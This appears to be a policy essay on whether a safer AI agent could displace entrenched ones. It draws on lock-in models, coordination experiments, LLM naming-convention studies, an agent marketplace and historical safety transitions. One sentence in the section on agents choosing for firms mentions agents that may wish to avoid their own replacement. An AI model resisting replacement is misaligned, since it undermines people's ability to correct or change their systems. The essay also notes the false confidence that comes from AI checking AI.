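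In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, free migration would cut the subsidy that the first existing user needs from just over 8 to just over 6. The remaining subsidy makes up for the safer agent's lack of other users.

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, think agents could also reduce the 6. Agents can translate between data formats, and where a company offers no interface for programs, they can operate its website as a person would, so they could in effect serve as converters between the safer agent and the old one. Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a test of website tasks, where the best score rose from about 9% in March 2023 to about 72% in January 2026. People score about 78%, so even an agent that matched them would fail more than a fifth of the time, and someone would have to find the failures. Marro and Torr also warn about security, terms of service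 that forbid automated access, and new lock-in to particular agent frameworks.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that short-lived agents cost so little to set up that firms can change providers "instantly". This may be true of an agent that a firm needs for one afternoon, but an agent kept for longer accumulates conversation history, permissions, connections to other software and tests tuned to one model's behaviour, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). An estimate in that paper puts the value of moving more work to open models at about $25 billion a year. The paper interprets this as a premium that users pay for reliability, integration and avoiding migration, but it doesn't separate the three. It also predicts that users will move if the difference in price or performance becomes large enough.

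The claim that switching costs will fall towards zero is weakest for the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves argue, as their main thesis, that the cost of doing work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, which depends on human time. Suppose a migration takes 900 hours of work and 100 hours of checking. Even if agents did the work for free, the firm would still need the 100 hours, and more if it trusted the agents less than its own staff. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly argues that when firms use coding agents to write their own software, someone still has to decide what the software should do and check the result. The paper also notes that the forecasts it cites, of firms building what they used to buy, are conditional arguments and not observations of customers leaving vendors.

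### Where the predictions conflict

| Source | Prediction | Levels of lock-in it reaches | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hila | Firms keep delegating although all would do better by checking | Practice of letting AI act; organisation chart, through lost skill | A gain from delegating when others do |
| Burnat and Davidson | Vendors do less about safety when customers can't easily leave | Vendor | Switching costs that weaken the customer's recourse |
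| Schieferdecker | Firms need a particular AI platform to produce their software | Model, vendor and protocol; staff skills | Tools and knowledge that don't transfer |
| Catalini and colleagues | Migration becomes almost free | Model and vendor; protocol only if partners will move | Cheap and reliable checking |
| Marro and Torr | Agents connect systems that were incompatible | Vendor and protocol | Platforms that can't keep agents out |
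| *The Headless Firm* | Firms change providers at will | Model and vendor | Agents that remain disposable |

Most of these predictions could be true together. Hila's equation contains no cost of changing vendor, so a firm might change vendors every month and still never check what its agents do. Catalini and colleagues expect a form of lock-in through staffing, because when agents take over entry-level work, fewer people gain the experience they would need to check agents later.

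Schieferdecker expects firms to become more dependent on vendors, which directly conflicts with Catalini and colleagues' expectation that the cost of leaving a vendor will collapse. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how many hours a firm spends moving from one agent to another, and how many of those hours go to checking. Even if Catalini and colleagues are right, low switching costs would not be enough to make vendors safe. In Burnat and Davidson's example, they lower the chance of harm from 37% to 21%, and most of the remaining improvement has to come from audits or liability.

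### Using agents to replace agents

If agents make migration cheap, they may also be the cheapest labour for replacing other agents. To install a safer agent, the wholesaler could have a migration agent copy the supplier records, rebuild the connections and run the old and new systems on the same 2,000 invoices. If the two systems disagreed on 3% of the invoices, people would have only 60 to examine, but people would miss any mistake that both systems made. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason, and they recommend checkers that don't share a model or data with the system they check.

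The migration agent would also need access to every supplier record and perhaps permission to change bank details. A firm that wanted to switch because it distrusted agents would therefore have to trust one with more access than usual during the move. Having people do the work would avoid this but would be slower and more expensive.

Agents would help much less if the wholesaler wanted to keep only a predictor and have people make the payments. Agents could move the records once, but the firm would still have to pay clerks every month. Low migration costs therefore favour a safer agent over a design that takes no action, even though LawZero's published safety argument covers only the predictor.

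Low switching costs would also make it easier to abandon a safer agent. In the earlier example where outsiders received part of the benefit, firms were better off with the incumbent even if they could all switch together at no cost. If a regulator persuaded those firms to adopt the safer agent and later relaxed its rules, they would benefit from switching back, and agents could handle the move.

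## Experiments on whether groups leave an inferior standard

Economists still argue over QWERTY partly because they can't agree on which keyboard is better. In a laboratory, researchers can make one option better by paying people more for choosing it. They can also give the worse option a head start, run the same market many times and count how often the group leaves that option.

### Two platforms and four players

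*The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested the keyboard story with a game in which two players of one type and two of another choose between two platforms. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), which repeated the experiment, compares the game to two buyers and two sellers who can trade on either of two islands. Each trader wants to meet traders from the other side, but would rather not compete with the other trader on their own side.

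In one version, every player earns 9 points a round if all four use the better platform and 7 if they all use the worse one. A player who switches alone has nobody to trade with and earns 1. Each market lasts 15 rounds. For the first five, only one platform is open, usually the worse one. After that, players can choose either platform each round.

In an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, the 80 participants never got stuck on the worse platform in 60 markets, according to a passage by the two researchers in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that a better platform had 90% of the market after four rounds, even though it arrived late and cost more to use. Hossain and Morgan concluded that getting stuck on an inferior platform is mostly a theoretical danger, with few real examples. A follow-up paper,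 *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), found that markets moved to the more efficient platform even where theory allowed both to survive.

However, players in this game can leave the worse platform fairly easily. Suppose all four are on it, and one buyer and one seller happen to switch in the same round. They still earn 7 each, so they lose nothing by switching. The two left behind drop to 5 each and can reach 9 by following together. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, by contrast, about 300 had to move before the safer agent was as attractive as the old one.

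In a blog post, Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment omits the lasting gains from each adoption and the random order of arrival that drive Arthur's model. In Hossain and Morgan's game, the same four players choose in every round, and their payoffs depend only on who is on which platform in that round. After five rounds of monopoly, the worse platform therefore has no installed base, and its only advantages are the players' habits and their guesses about what the others will do. A player also gains nothing when someone of the same type joins, whereas a wholesaler may well benefit when other wholesalers use the same agent, because the vendor learns from them too.

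Heggedal and Helland point out that the game has an equilibrium in which all four players stay on the worse platform, since each would lose by leaving alone. Bozzo is therefore wrong to describe the better platform as the only equilibrium. The players did overcome a real coordination problem, but the worse platform lacked the accumulated advantages of an established technology.

### A small change in the payoffs

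Heggedal and Helland ran their version with 108 Norwegian business students, who earned about 196 kroner each for 75 minutes. The 48 who played with the original payoffs behaved much like Hossain and Morgan's participants. For the other 60, Heggedal and Helland changed one number in each payoff table. In the version described above, a player on the worse platform with both traders from the other side and no competitor earned 19 points instead of 8.

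That can't happen when all four players are together, and it never changes which platform is a player's best reply to the others. Standard theory therefore predicts no effect. But in the last of the three markets each student played, the better platform's average share was 97% with the original payoffs and only 36% with the changed ones.

Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat choices that had paid well before, which would explain why a lucky payoff of 19 could draw someone back to the worse platform. They interpret the large payoff as a high rent, an unusually large profit from a favourable position. Similarly, a supplier that kept the old AI agent after its competitors had switched might have the remaining customers to itself for a while, which would give it a reason not to switch.

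The groups that failed kept switching between platforms rather than getting locked in to one. In the last market, 27% of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland state that these are not QWERTY outcomes. The experiment shows that agreement on a better standard can be fragile, which is a different problem from being unable to leave a bad one.

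Their results on head starts are closer to lock-in. In the last market with the changed payoffs above, the better platform averaged 24% if the worse one had come first and 51% if the better one had. After allowing for players' learning and habits, Heggedal and Helland estimate that an inferior incumbent lowers the chance of choosing the better platform by 11 percentage points. With the original payoffs, the estimate is a less certain 9 points. Five rounds of history therefore had some effect even though they left behind no equipment, contracts or trained staff.

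### How large a minority can overturn a convention

Four players can agree by chance more easily than a larger group can. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was and saw only their own choices and their partners'. Each group soon agreed on a name.

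The researchers then added people who were working for them and who always used the same alternative name. Where these people made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name in the final round. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra person working for the researchers determined whether the others switched.

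Centola and colleagues explain the sharp change with a model in which people remember their last dozen or so encounters and choose the name most likely to match the next partner's. If a quarter of encounters are with the minority, its name will make up more than half of a person's last twelve encounters about 1.4% of the time. At 15%, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so once switches are frequent enough, they can lead to more switches. The tipping point rises with longer memories, but in the model it stays well below half the group even when people remember more than 100 encounters.

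Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to hold everywhere. Earlier estimates ran from 10% to 40%, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) notes several observations suggesting that much smaller groups may be enough. Neither name in the experiment was better, so the new one faced a harder test than a superior late arrival would. But the committed minority worked for the researchers and could ignore the penalties for failing to match. Firms that adopted a safer agent early would bear the costs of not matching others, unless a government or a large customer covered them.

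### When everyone would gain by changing

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) removed the paid minority and left ordinary participants to decide whether to switch first. They ran the experiment with 1,020 students in 54 groups, usually of 20. In each round, people met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so all the groups settled on it. Then, one by one, participants began to earn more from green, until everyone did. Participants who failed to match their partner received a penalty, which increased with the number of people in the group who chose the other colour, so the first to switch faced the largest penalty.

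If *b* is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty, the tipping threshold, meaning the share of the group that has to choose green before green pays better for everyone else, is

0.5 − 0.5 × *b* / *p*

Some people will move before that point because they expect their example to speed up the change. If someone expects to bring it forward by *g* rounds, that person's own threshold is

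0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + *g*) × *b* / *p*

A person with a threshold of zero is willing to go first. When the group's tipping threshold is 43%, going first is worthwhile only for someone who expects it to bring the change forward by about six rounds. When the tipping threshold is 30%, one and a half rounds is enough. With the average and spread of *g* that Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data, about 1% of people would go first at the 43% threshold and 55% at the 30% threshold.

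| What the researchers did | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 43% | 0 |
| Raised the benefit of green | 30% | 6 |
| Lowered the penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Let participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Held a poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Told participants which colour people in other groups preferred at each stage | 43% | 4 |
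| Used groups of ten | 43% | 3 |
| Rewarded the four people who had chosen the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 |
| Showed everyone's choices at once | 43% | 1 |

All six groups in the standard version kept blue, although the participants knew how and when preferences would shift. Participants who could set the penalty made matters worse by raising it over time. Andreoni and colleagues think these participants wanted to avoid the cost of the transition, and perhaps to retaliate after losing money to people who had chosen the other colour. A standards body made up of existing users might similarly make things harder for firms that left.

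A poll led five out of six groups to leave the inferior standard without altering anyone's payoff. Showing everyone's current choices had no such effect, and people made fewer attempts to start a change than in the standard version. If these results carried over to AI, publishing how few firms had adopted a safer agent could discourage other firms from adopting it, while publishing a survey in which most firms said they would switch if others did might help them switch.

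The reward for early movers produced leaders every time, but the other members followed in only half of the groups. Andreoni and colleagues point out that such a reward gives no incentive to people who are slightly less willing to move. The subsidies in the 1,000-firm example avoid this problem because they continue until switching pays for itself.

The first formula gives a tipping threshold of 30% for that example, since the safer agent is worth 4 more than the old one by itself and the network is worth 10. That is the same threshold as in the condition where all six groups changed. If each firm must also pay 2 to switch, the threshold rises to 40%. Andreoni and colleagues' model predicts that groups will rarely change above about 35%, so even a moderate switching cost could keep the old agent in place. The comparison is rough, because the participants could choose again every round, whereas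 a firm may have to keep its choice for years.

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups for which the researchers varied the threshold or let participants set it. It also predicted outcomes in conditions that the researchers had left out when estimating it. But all these groups would have gained by changing, so the experiment provides no evidence about a safer agent whose benefits go mainly to outsiders. Firms polled about such an agent might truthfully say that they prefer the old one.

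### What the participants did not have at stake

People in all of these experiments played for small sums, averaging $36.10 in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, including $10 for turning up. They could change their minds and risk only a few rounds of low earnings. They had not bought equipment, dismissed clerks or signed a three-year contract, all of which the wholesaler would have done before a safer agent reached the market.

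Where one option was better, the participants could also see that from the payoffs. A firm comparing two AI agents can't see so directly which is better, especially if they differ in the risk of a rare accident. Both simplifications make it easier to leave an inferior standard than it would be in business, so the absence of lock-in in Hossain and Morgan's experiments is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. The failures in Andreoni and colleagues' groups are more worrying, because they happened even though everyone knew that change would be beneficial.

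Limits on communication make it harder to leave a standard in the laboratory than in a market. Heggedal and Helland, for instance, enforced strict silence, whereas firms can hold meetings, sign agreements and read the trade press. The experiments also leave out vendors, who could make leaving easier or harder. The owner of a new system might pay firms to move, while the owner of the old one might cut its price or block connections.

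*Do traders learn to select efficient market institutions?* reports an experiment closer to a market with vendors, in which buyers and sellers chose between two ways of organising trade. In one setting, both remained in use because sellers' profits shrank in the more efficient market, while the other offered them higher profits but fewer and fewer customers. Buyers followed low prices. If a safer AI design mainly benefited customers and reduced the profits of the firms that sell through it, some of those firms would have a reason to stay with the old design.

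### When agents do the choosing

So far people have made all the choices, but the wholesaler could instead tell its agent to find a better way of processing invoices. The agent would search for products, question the vendors, compare the answers and perhaps place the order. A late arrival would then have to persuade the incumbent itself. Ordinary habits in how language models choose could be enough to keep the newcomer out, even if the agent has no wish to avoid replacement, which researchers test separately.

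Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming experiment for groups of 24 simulated agents. The agents met in random pairs and each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points for a match and losing points for a mismatch. For each choice, the model was given a description of the agent's last five encounters and asked to predict the agent's next pick. The model was not told that the agent belonged to a group.

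The team tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups using each model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. In a version with two letters, agents that matched their first partner used the same letter next time in 99.4% of cases, while agents that failed to match switched letters in 97.3% of cases. Once everyone agreed, the group kept its letter indefinitely.

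The agents also developed preferences that did not appear when the team tested them individually. When choosing between two letters, they showed no bias in their first encounter but leaned towards one letter by the third. Given two histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped, one model chose M 85% of the time in one case and Q only 45% in the other. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. As among people, a large enough minority could overturn a convention, but it had to be larger when the models favoured the established letter. A similar bias could hinder or help a safer design, and a buyer would not detect it by testing a single agent.

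Critics argued that the models might only be reproducing patterns from their training data, and that repeating a word that has worked is trivial for a model. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that this overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The criticism matters most for whether the result generalises, because models that recognised a well-known game might behave differently when choosing accounting software. The four models are also old, and an agent that remembers only five encounters has little history to weigh against a newcomer. Centola and colleagues' model implies that agents with longer memories would be harder to convince.

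Training could favour incumbents more directly when a coding agent chooses a programming language or a software library (a package of ready-made code). Models learn from existing programs, which contain many examples of established libraries and few or none of a library released last month, so the agent may well choose what it has seen most often. Later models might then learn from the programs it wrote, which would give the popular library a further advantage, much as in Arthur's model. Neither the naming experiments nor the platform games test this, because their options start with no record of earlier use.

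### Buying from whoever answers first

A Microsoft-led team studied agents as buyers in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The market uses invented data on Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search the listings, send questions, receive offers and pay.

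The leading models came close to the best possible result for customers only when the search gave them ideal options, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that a fast response was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

A new supplier with a quick agent could also benefit from the bias toward whoever answers first, but a business whose prices and stock are already connected to the marketplace can probably respond sooner than one that is still setting up. A seller's agent could also lose a sale to a less careful rival while it waits for a guardrail to estimate the risk of an offer, or for a person to approve it. Businesses would then have a reason to avoid the safer agent even if it made better offers and cost the same.

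This bias should be easier to correct than most causes of lock-in. A marketplace could hold all offers until a fixed time and release them together, so that answering in one second would have no advantage over answering in thirty. The firm that owns the buying agent could also require it to collect several offers before choosing. Either rule would let a slower, more careful supplier compete on quality, provided the agent judged quality well.

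## Safer technologies that arrived late and still won

Railways, refiners and film studios each eventually gave up an entrenched technology for a safer one, even though they had a lot of equipment to scrap and many staff to retrain, which participants in a laboratory do not. In most such cases the change took decades and needed a law.

### Railway couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, a brakeman joined two American freight cars by standing between them, guiding an iron link into a slot and dropping a pin through it as the cars met. He and other brakemen stopped the train by running along the roofs and turning a hand brake on each car. In 1889, coupling accidents alone killed about 300 railway workers and injured about 6,800.

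Safer equipment already existed. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and in 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked on impact. Almost all passenger trains had changed to air brakes by 1877 (Usselman, 1984, *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*), but fewer than 8% of freight cars had them in 1889.

Usselman attributes much of this delay to the constant exchange of freight cars between railroads. A company that fitted brakes to its own cars would soon see them leave on another line, while it hauled other companies' cars that had none. The brake works through an air pipe running the length of the train, and a car without the pipe cuts off every car behind it. If only one company bought brakes, it would therefore get little for its money, much like the first firm to leave an established network in the economic models.

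The brake also wasn't ready for long freight trains. In trials on the Burlington railroad in 1886, the front cars slowed well before the rear ones, which sent violent shocks through the train. Westinghouse enlarged the pipe and altered the valves, and by late 1887 the brakes acted almost at once along the whole train.

Railroad superintendents had so many rival coupler designs to choose from that they tended to put off the decision, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. In 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars, adopted the outline of Janney's coupler, and Janney gave up his patent rights in that outline the next year. Manufacturers could then vary the mechanism, but every coupler had to work with every other, as Webb explains in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*.

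Even with a standard, only about a quarter of railway equipment had automatic couplers by 1893, when Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act. The law, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, gave railroads until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to all cars in interstate traffic. It also required each train to have enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed. A railroad that met the brake requirement could refuse cars from other lines that didn't, so the need to exchange cars, which had given railroads a reason to wait, now encouraged them to comply. Each violation carried a penalty of $100, and courts could no longer treat a worker injured by an illegal car as having accepted the risk.

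The railroads paid for the equipment, and many asked for more time because of the depression of the 1890s. The law became fully effective only in 1900, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*. Webb's figures show that by 1910, 99.3% of equipment had automatic couplers and over 98% had train brakes. Freight brakes took about 23 years to go from a workable design to nearly universal use.

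Scholars disagree about whether the railroads were wrong to wait. The economist Albert Fishlow found that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested the delay was rational. Usselman answers that managers at the time didn't understand the economic effects well enough to make that calculation. Either way, the calculation measures the companies' gains, while the brakemen suffered most of the injuries.

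### Matches that poisoned the people who made them

White phosphorus matches lit on any rough surface, but the phosphorus gave many of the workers who made them phossy jaw, a disease that destroys the jawbone. Swedish manufacturers had sold a safer match since the 1850s, but it lit only on a special strip, and many customers preferred matches they could strike anywhere. In 1898 two French chemists patented a formula for strike-anywhere matches that used phosphorus sesquisulfide, which is much less poisonous than white phosphorus.

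Seven European countries agreed to ban white phosphorus matches in the Bern Convention of 1906, but the United States did not sign. The physician Alice Hamilton recalled that doctors had assured her American factories were too clean for workers to get phossy jaw, a disease caused by white phosphorus. An investigator, John Andrews, then showed her a report of more than 150 cases, according to her account quoted in Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017).

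Moss (1994) reports in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* that nearly everyone concerned supported banning white phosphorus, but no state wanted to act first. White phosphorus was cheaper than the alternatives, so a state that acted alone would have put its own factories at a disadvantage. In Farrell and Saloner's models, firms show the same reluctance to go first.

A patent also stood in the way of a ban. The Diamond Match Company, which dominated the American industry, held the national rights to the French formula, so a ban would have left its competitors with no legal way to make a strike-anywhere match. President Taft publicly asked Diamond to give up the patent, which it did in January 1911. In April 1912 Congress imposed a tax of 2 cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches, starting in July 1913. This came to 10 cents on a box of 500, enough to price the matches out of the market.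 Congress chose a tax because many lawyers doubted that it had the power to ban manufacturing within a state. *White Phosphorus Matches*, the tax code chapter containing the law, also required any remaining manufacturers to register, post bonds and stamp every packet.

Manufacturers paid to convert their factories, and Diamond gave up its royalties. The change took about 15 years from the French patent, but its last stage was quick because a match burns for a few seconds and users had no old equipment to replace. Knowledge of the harm had not been enough to end the use of white phosphorus. An 1888 strike by women at the Bryant & May factory in London helped make phossy jaw notorious, yet Britain's ban on white phosphorus matches did not take effect until 1910.

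### Laws that came before the substitute

Both American laws required something manufacturers already knew how to make. Governments have also sometimes set limits that no existing product could meet, which policy researchers call technology forcing. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered cuts of about 90% in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by the 1975 model year, although no carmaker yet had a mass-market car that complied.

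Most carmakers chose the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases as they pass over a thin layer of platinum or similar metals. Lead ruins that layer, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol, but refiners had been adding lead since the 1920s to stop engines knocking. To make sure drivers could find fuel, the Environmental Protection Agency required larger filling stations to sell unleaded by July 1974, shortly before the cars arrived.

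The agency also required a narrow nozzle on unleaded pumps and a narrow filler opening on cars that needed unleaded. Most older cars could use the new pumps, but the wide leaded nozzle did not fit the new cars. As new cars replaced old ones, demand therefore gradually shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol. Because leaded petrol was cheaper, some drivers used funnels or widened the opening to put it in new cars.

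Refiners challenged the lead limits in court and lost in 1976. Refiners and carmakers bore the first costs, then passed much of them on to motorists through higher prices. During the 1980s the agency let refiners that cut lead quickly sell their unused allowances to those that needed more time. Leaded petrol became illegal for American road vehicles in 1996, 22 years after the pump rule. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

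Hamilton, the physician who had seen the report on match workers, warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but health warnings alone did not overcome resistance to removing the lead. That resistance weakened after carmakers, also a powerful industry, came to need unleaded petrol, which refiners were reluctant to sell.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the safer new technology. From the 1930s they replaced refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia, which could poison people in their kitchens. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At that time, chemical companies had candidate substitutes for the main refrigerant but were not yet producing any of them on a large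 scale.

The treaty at first required countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced it would stop making CFCs, and as substitutes became available, governments agreed to phase out nearly all CFCs by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 elsewhere. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes too, often at higher prices. Countries in the treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, which put economic pressure on holdouts, much as the right to refuse freight cars had done with railroads.

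Customers paid more for new equipment, and richer countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. The new refrigerants usually needed different oils and often different parts, so most owners kept their old refrigerators until they wore out. The main substitutes don't harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

In both cases, technology forcing put pressure on large companies that had their own laboratories and a fair idea of where to look for a substitute. It works less well when nobody knows how to make one, because the government must then postpone the deadline or close down an industry. Even in the successful American cases, the government gave railroads two more years to comply and postponed several emission limits for carmakers.

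### Rust in new Android code

Much of Android, Google's mobile operating system, is written in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory outside the space reserved for a piece of data. Attackers can use such a mistake to take over a phone. Rust, a language whose first stable version appeared in 2015, prevents most of these mistakes before the program runs. But no law required Google to adopt Rust, and the company already had millions of lines of C and C++ and programmers trained to write them.

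Google left most of Android's old code alone. *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) states that Google aimed to move new development to safer languages over time, and that about 21% of the new low-level code in that version was in Rust. Google also built tools that let Rust work with the existing C++, so a team could write one new component in Rust without changing the rest.

This improved security faster than one might expect, for a reason that Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) explains with some simple mathematics. Programmers keep finding and fixing flaws, so old code has fewer left. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, the share of the original flaws still present after *t* years is

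*e*^(−*t* / 2.5)

Five-year-old code has about 13.5% as many flaws per line as new code, or about 7.4 times fewer. The difference is 3.4 times with the longer flaw lifetimes found in a study of open-source software. Most of the danger is therefore in the newest code, which is also the easiest for a company to write differently.

Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number also fell, from 223 a year to fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the drop in share wasn't just due to other flaws becoming more common. The latest figures, in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), put the share below 20% for the first time. Google was also improving its C and C++ code over these years, so the move to Rust may not account for the whole decline.

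Vander Stoep, who works at Google, estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines, and researchers have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code had another 99 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 20 per million lines, still about 50 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

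Google paid for the training and tools, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to make Rust work better with C++. Besides the security gains, programmers had to withdraw medium and large changes about four times less often in Rust than in C++, and reviews took about 25% less time. Vander Stoep concludes that "the safer path is now also the faster one." Saving its own programmers' time is probably why Google needed no legal deadline, unlike the railroads, whose automatic couplers mainly protected brakemen.

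The displacement is far from complete. In 2024 most Android code was still in languages without these protections. Google's own net additions in Rust first exceeded those in C++ in 2025, and only slightly.

### Safety film's forty-year wait

Early cinema used film made from cellulose nitrate, which was clear, flexible and strong, according to Film Atlas, but also highly flammable. International Projectionist (1951) warned that poorly kept reels could catch fire after several hours in storage at 120°F (49°C). Eastman Kodak, the leading film manufacturer, began experimenting in 1906 with cellulose acetate, which is no more flammable than paper.

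By 1909 Kodak thought it had a replacement. *Progress in Film Fire Prevention* (1940), in the journal of the Society of Motion Picture Engineers, says that George Eastman met the leading film producers and they quickly agreed that Kodak would supply only acetate film. The new film ran on existing projectors, and the most important supplier and customers had promised to switch together. In economic models of lock-in, those two conditions would have solved most of the problem.

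But the acetate film was weaker than nitrate and turned brittle with use, and the rough projectors of the time made this worse. In 1911 the producers asked Kodak to release them from the agreement, and they went back to nitrate. Acetate remained in use mainly for home movies, although *Safety bases* notes that it cost more to make.

Cinemas managed the danger instead. Britain's Cinematograph Act of 1909, for example, led to rules requiring fire-resistant enclosures around projectors showing flammable film. These precautions protected audiences but also made it easier to keep using nitrate film, much as guardrails might make it easier to keep using an AI agent.

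Safety film had existed for about 39 years when Kodak introduced a better acetate version in the late 1940s. International Projectionist's *Safety Film* (1948) predicted that nitrate would remain in use only until manufacturers had expanded their factories. Kodak stopped making nitrate motion picture film in 1951, according to the National Park Service's *History of Film Types Timeline*, about three years after the better film came out. Kodak paid for the research and much of the new manufacturing.

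*Progress in Film Fire Prevention* attributes the failure of 1911 to the film's poor performance, not to a lack of cooperation by producers. The paper appeared in an industry journal and may be biased in the industry's favor, but the speed of the change after 1948 supports its account. Nobody can know whether a legal deadline in 1911 would have led Kodak to develop the better film sooner.

### The failures that histories leave out

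A historian writing in 1930 would have counted safety film as a failure in professional cinema. It counts as a success here only because nitrate film later disappeared. Choosing cases by their outcome distorts the lessons drawn from them. Suppose 100 industries each had visible injuries and a safer alternative, and ten of them switched. Someone who studied only those ten would find visible injuries every time and might conclude that visible injuries cause industries to switch, even though the other 90 had the same injuries and didn't switch.

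To learn how much a condition helps, a historian has to include industries that met it and still didn't switch. These are harder to find, because people seldom write about switches that never happened. One example is European rail freight, where workers still fasten the couplings on most wagons by hand. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022), a blog post, wrongly claims that European nations had mandated automatic couplers years before the United States. Critics of the light-water reactor would also count nuclear power as a failure to switch.

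European railways knew about automatic couplers, and their workers faced similar dangers. But wagons crossed national borders, and no single legislature could set a conversion date for the whole network. This suggests that the American deadline mattered, although European wagons' side buffers and different couplings also made conversion harder.

Comparing two parts of the same industry avoids some of these difficulties. American passenger trains adopted the air brake within about eight years, without a federal law requiring it, while the same companies took about forty years to put it on nearly all their freight cars. Passenger trains were shorter, so the early brake worked well on them, and exchanging their cars between companies caused fewer problems. The people at risk were paying customers. Because these differences occurred together, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

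### Six conditions compared

| Condition | Couplers and air brakes | Matches | Unleaded petrol | CFC substitutes | Rust in Android | Safety film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute of equal performance | Yes, for freight brakes from 1887 | Yes, from 1898 | Yes, in cars designed for it | Only after the treaty | Yes, and faster to work with | Not until the late 1940s |
| Legal deadline | 1898, extended to 1900 | 1913 | 1974 for pumps, 1996 for a ban | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 elsewhere | None | None that ended its use |
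| Compatibility | Yes, through a shared standard | Yes | Yes, with most older cars | Limited | Yes, through tools linking it to C++ | Yes, with existing projectors |
| Concentrated industry | No, but it had strong associations | Yes | Yes | Yes | One company decides | Yes |
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Smog more than lead | Yes, from 1985 | Mainly to specialists | Yes |
| Replacement in new units first | No, old cars had to comply too | Matches have no lasting units | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, in new prints |

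Safety film met four of the six conditions and still failed in 1911, which suggests that equal performance is especially important. CFCs are the main exception, because governments acted before a full replacement was ready. They could act this early partly because manufacturers had promising candidates and the first targets allowed several years to develop them.

A concentrated industry seems to help but isn't essential, since hundreds of American railroads changed under a single law. Rust shows that an owner may not need a deadline if it gets enough of the benefit itself. The table covers only six cases, all eventual or partial successes, so it can suggest which conditions matter but can't be used to estimate the odds of success.

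### What safer AI has and what it lacks

The most important thing missing is a substitute that performs as well as today's agents. LawZero does not yet have a product that could handle the wholesaler's invoices. Releasing a safer agent too early could even be harmful. If 50 wholesalers adopted one that paid suppliers late, they would probably switch back, as the film producers did, and others would be slower to try safer agents.

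Rust's history suggests that a safer agent would spread most easily if it also saved its users money. If the agent's honest estimates of risk meant that the wholesaler spent fewer hours recovering mistaken payments, the wholesaler would have a reason to switch even if it didn't care about outsiders. It would have less reason to switch if the main benefit were a lower chance of a disaster elsewhere, much like railroads before Congress passed a law in 1893 requiring automatic couplers.

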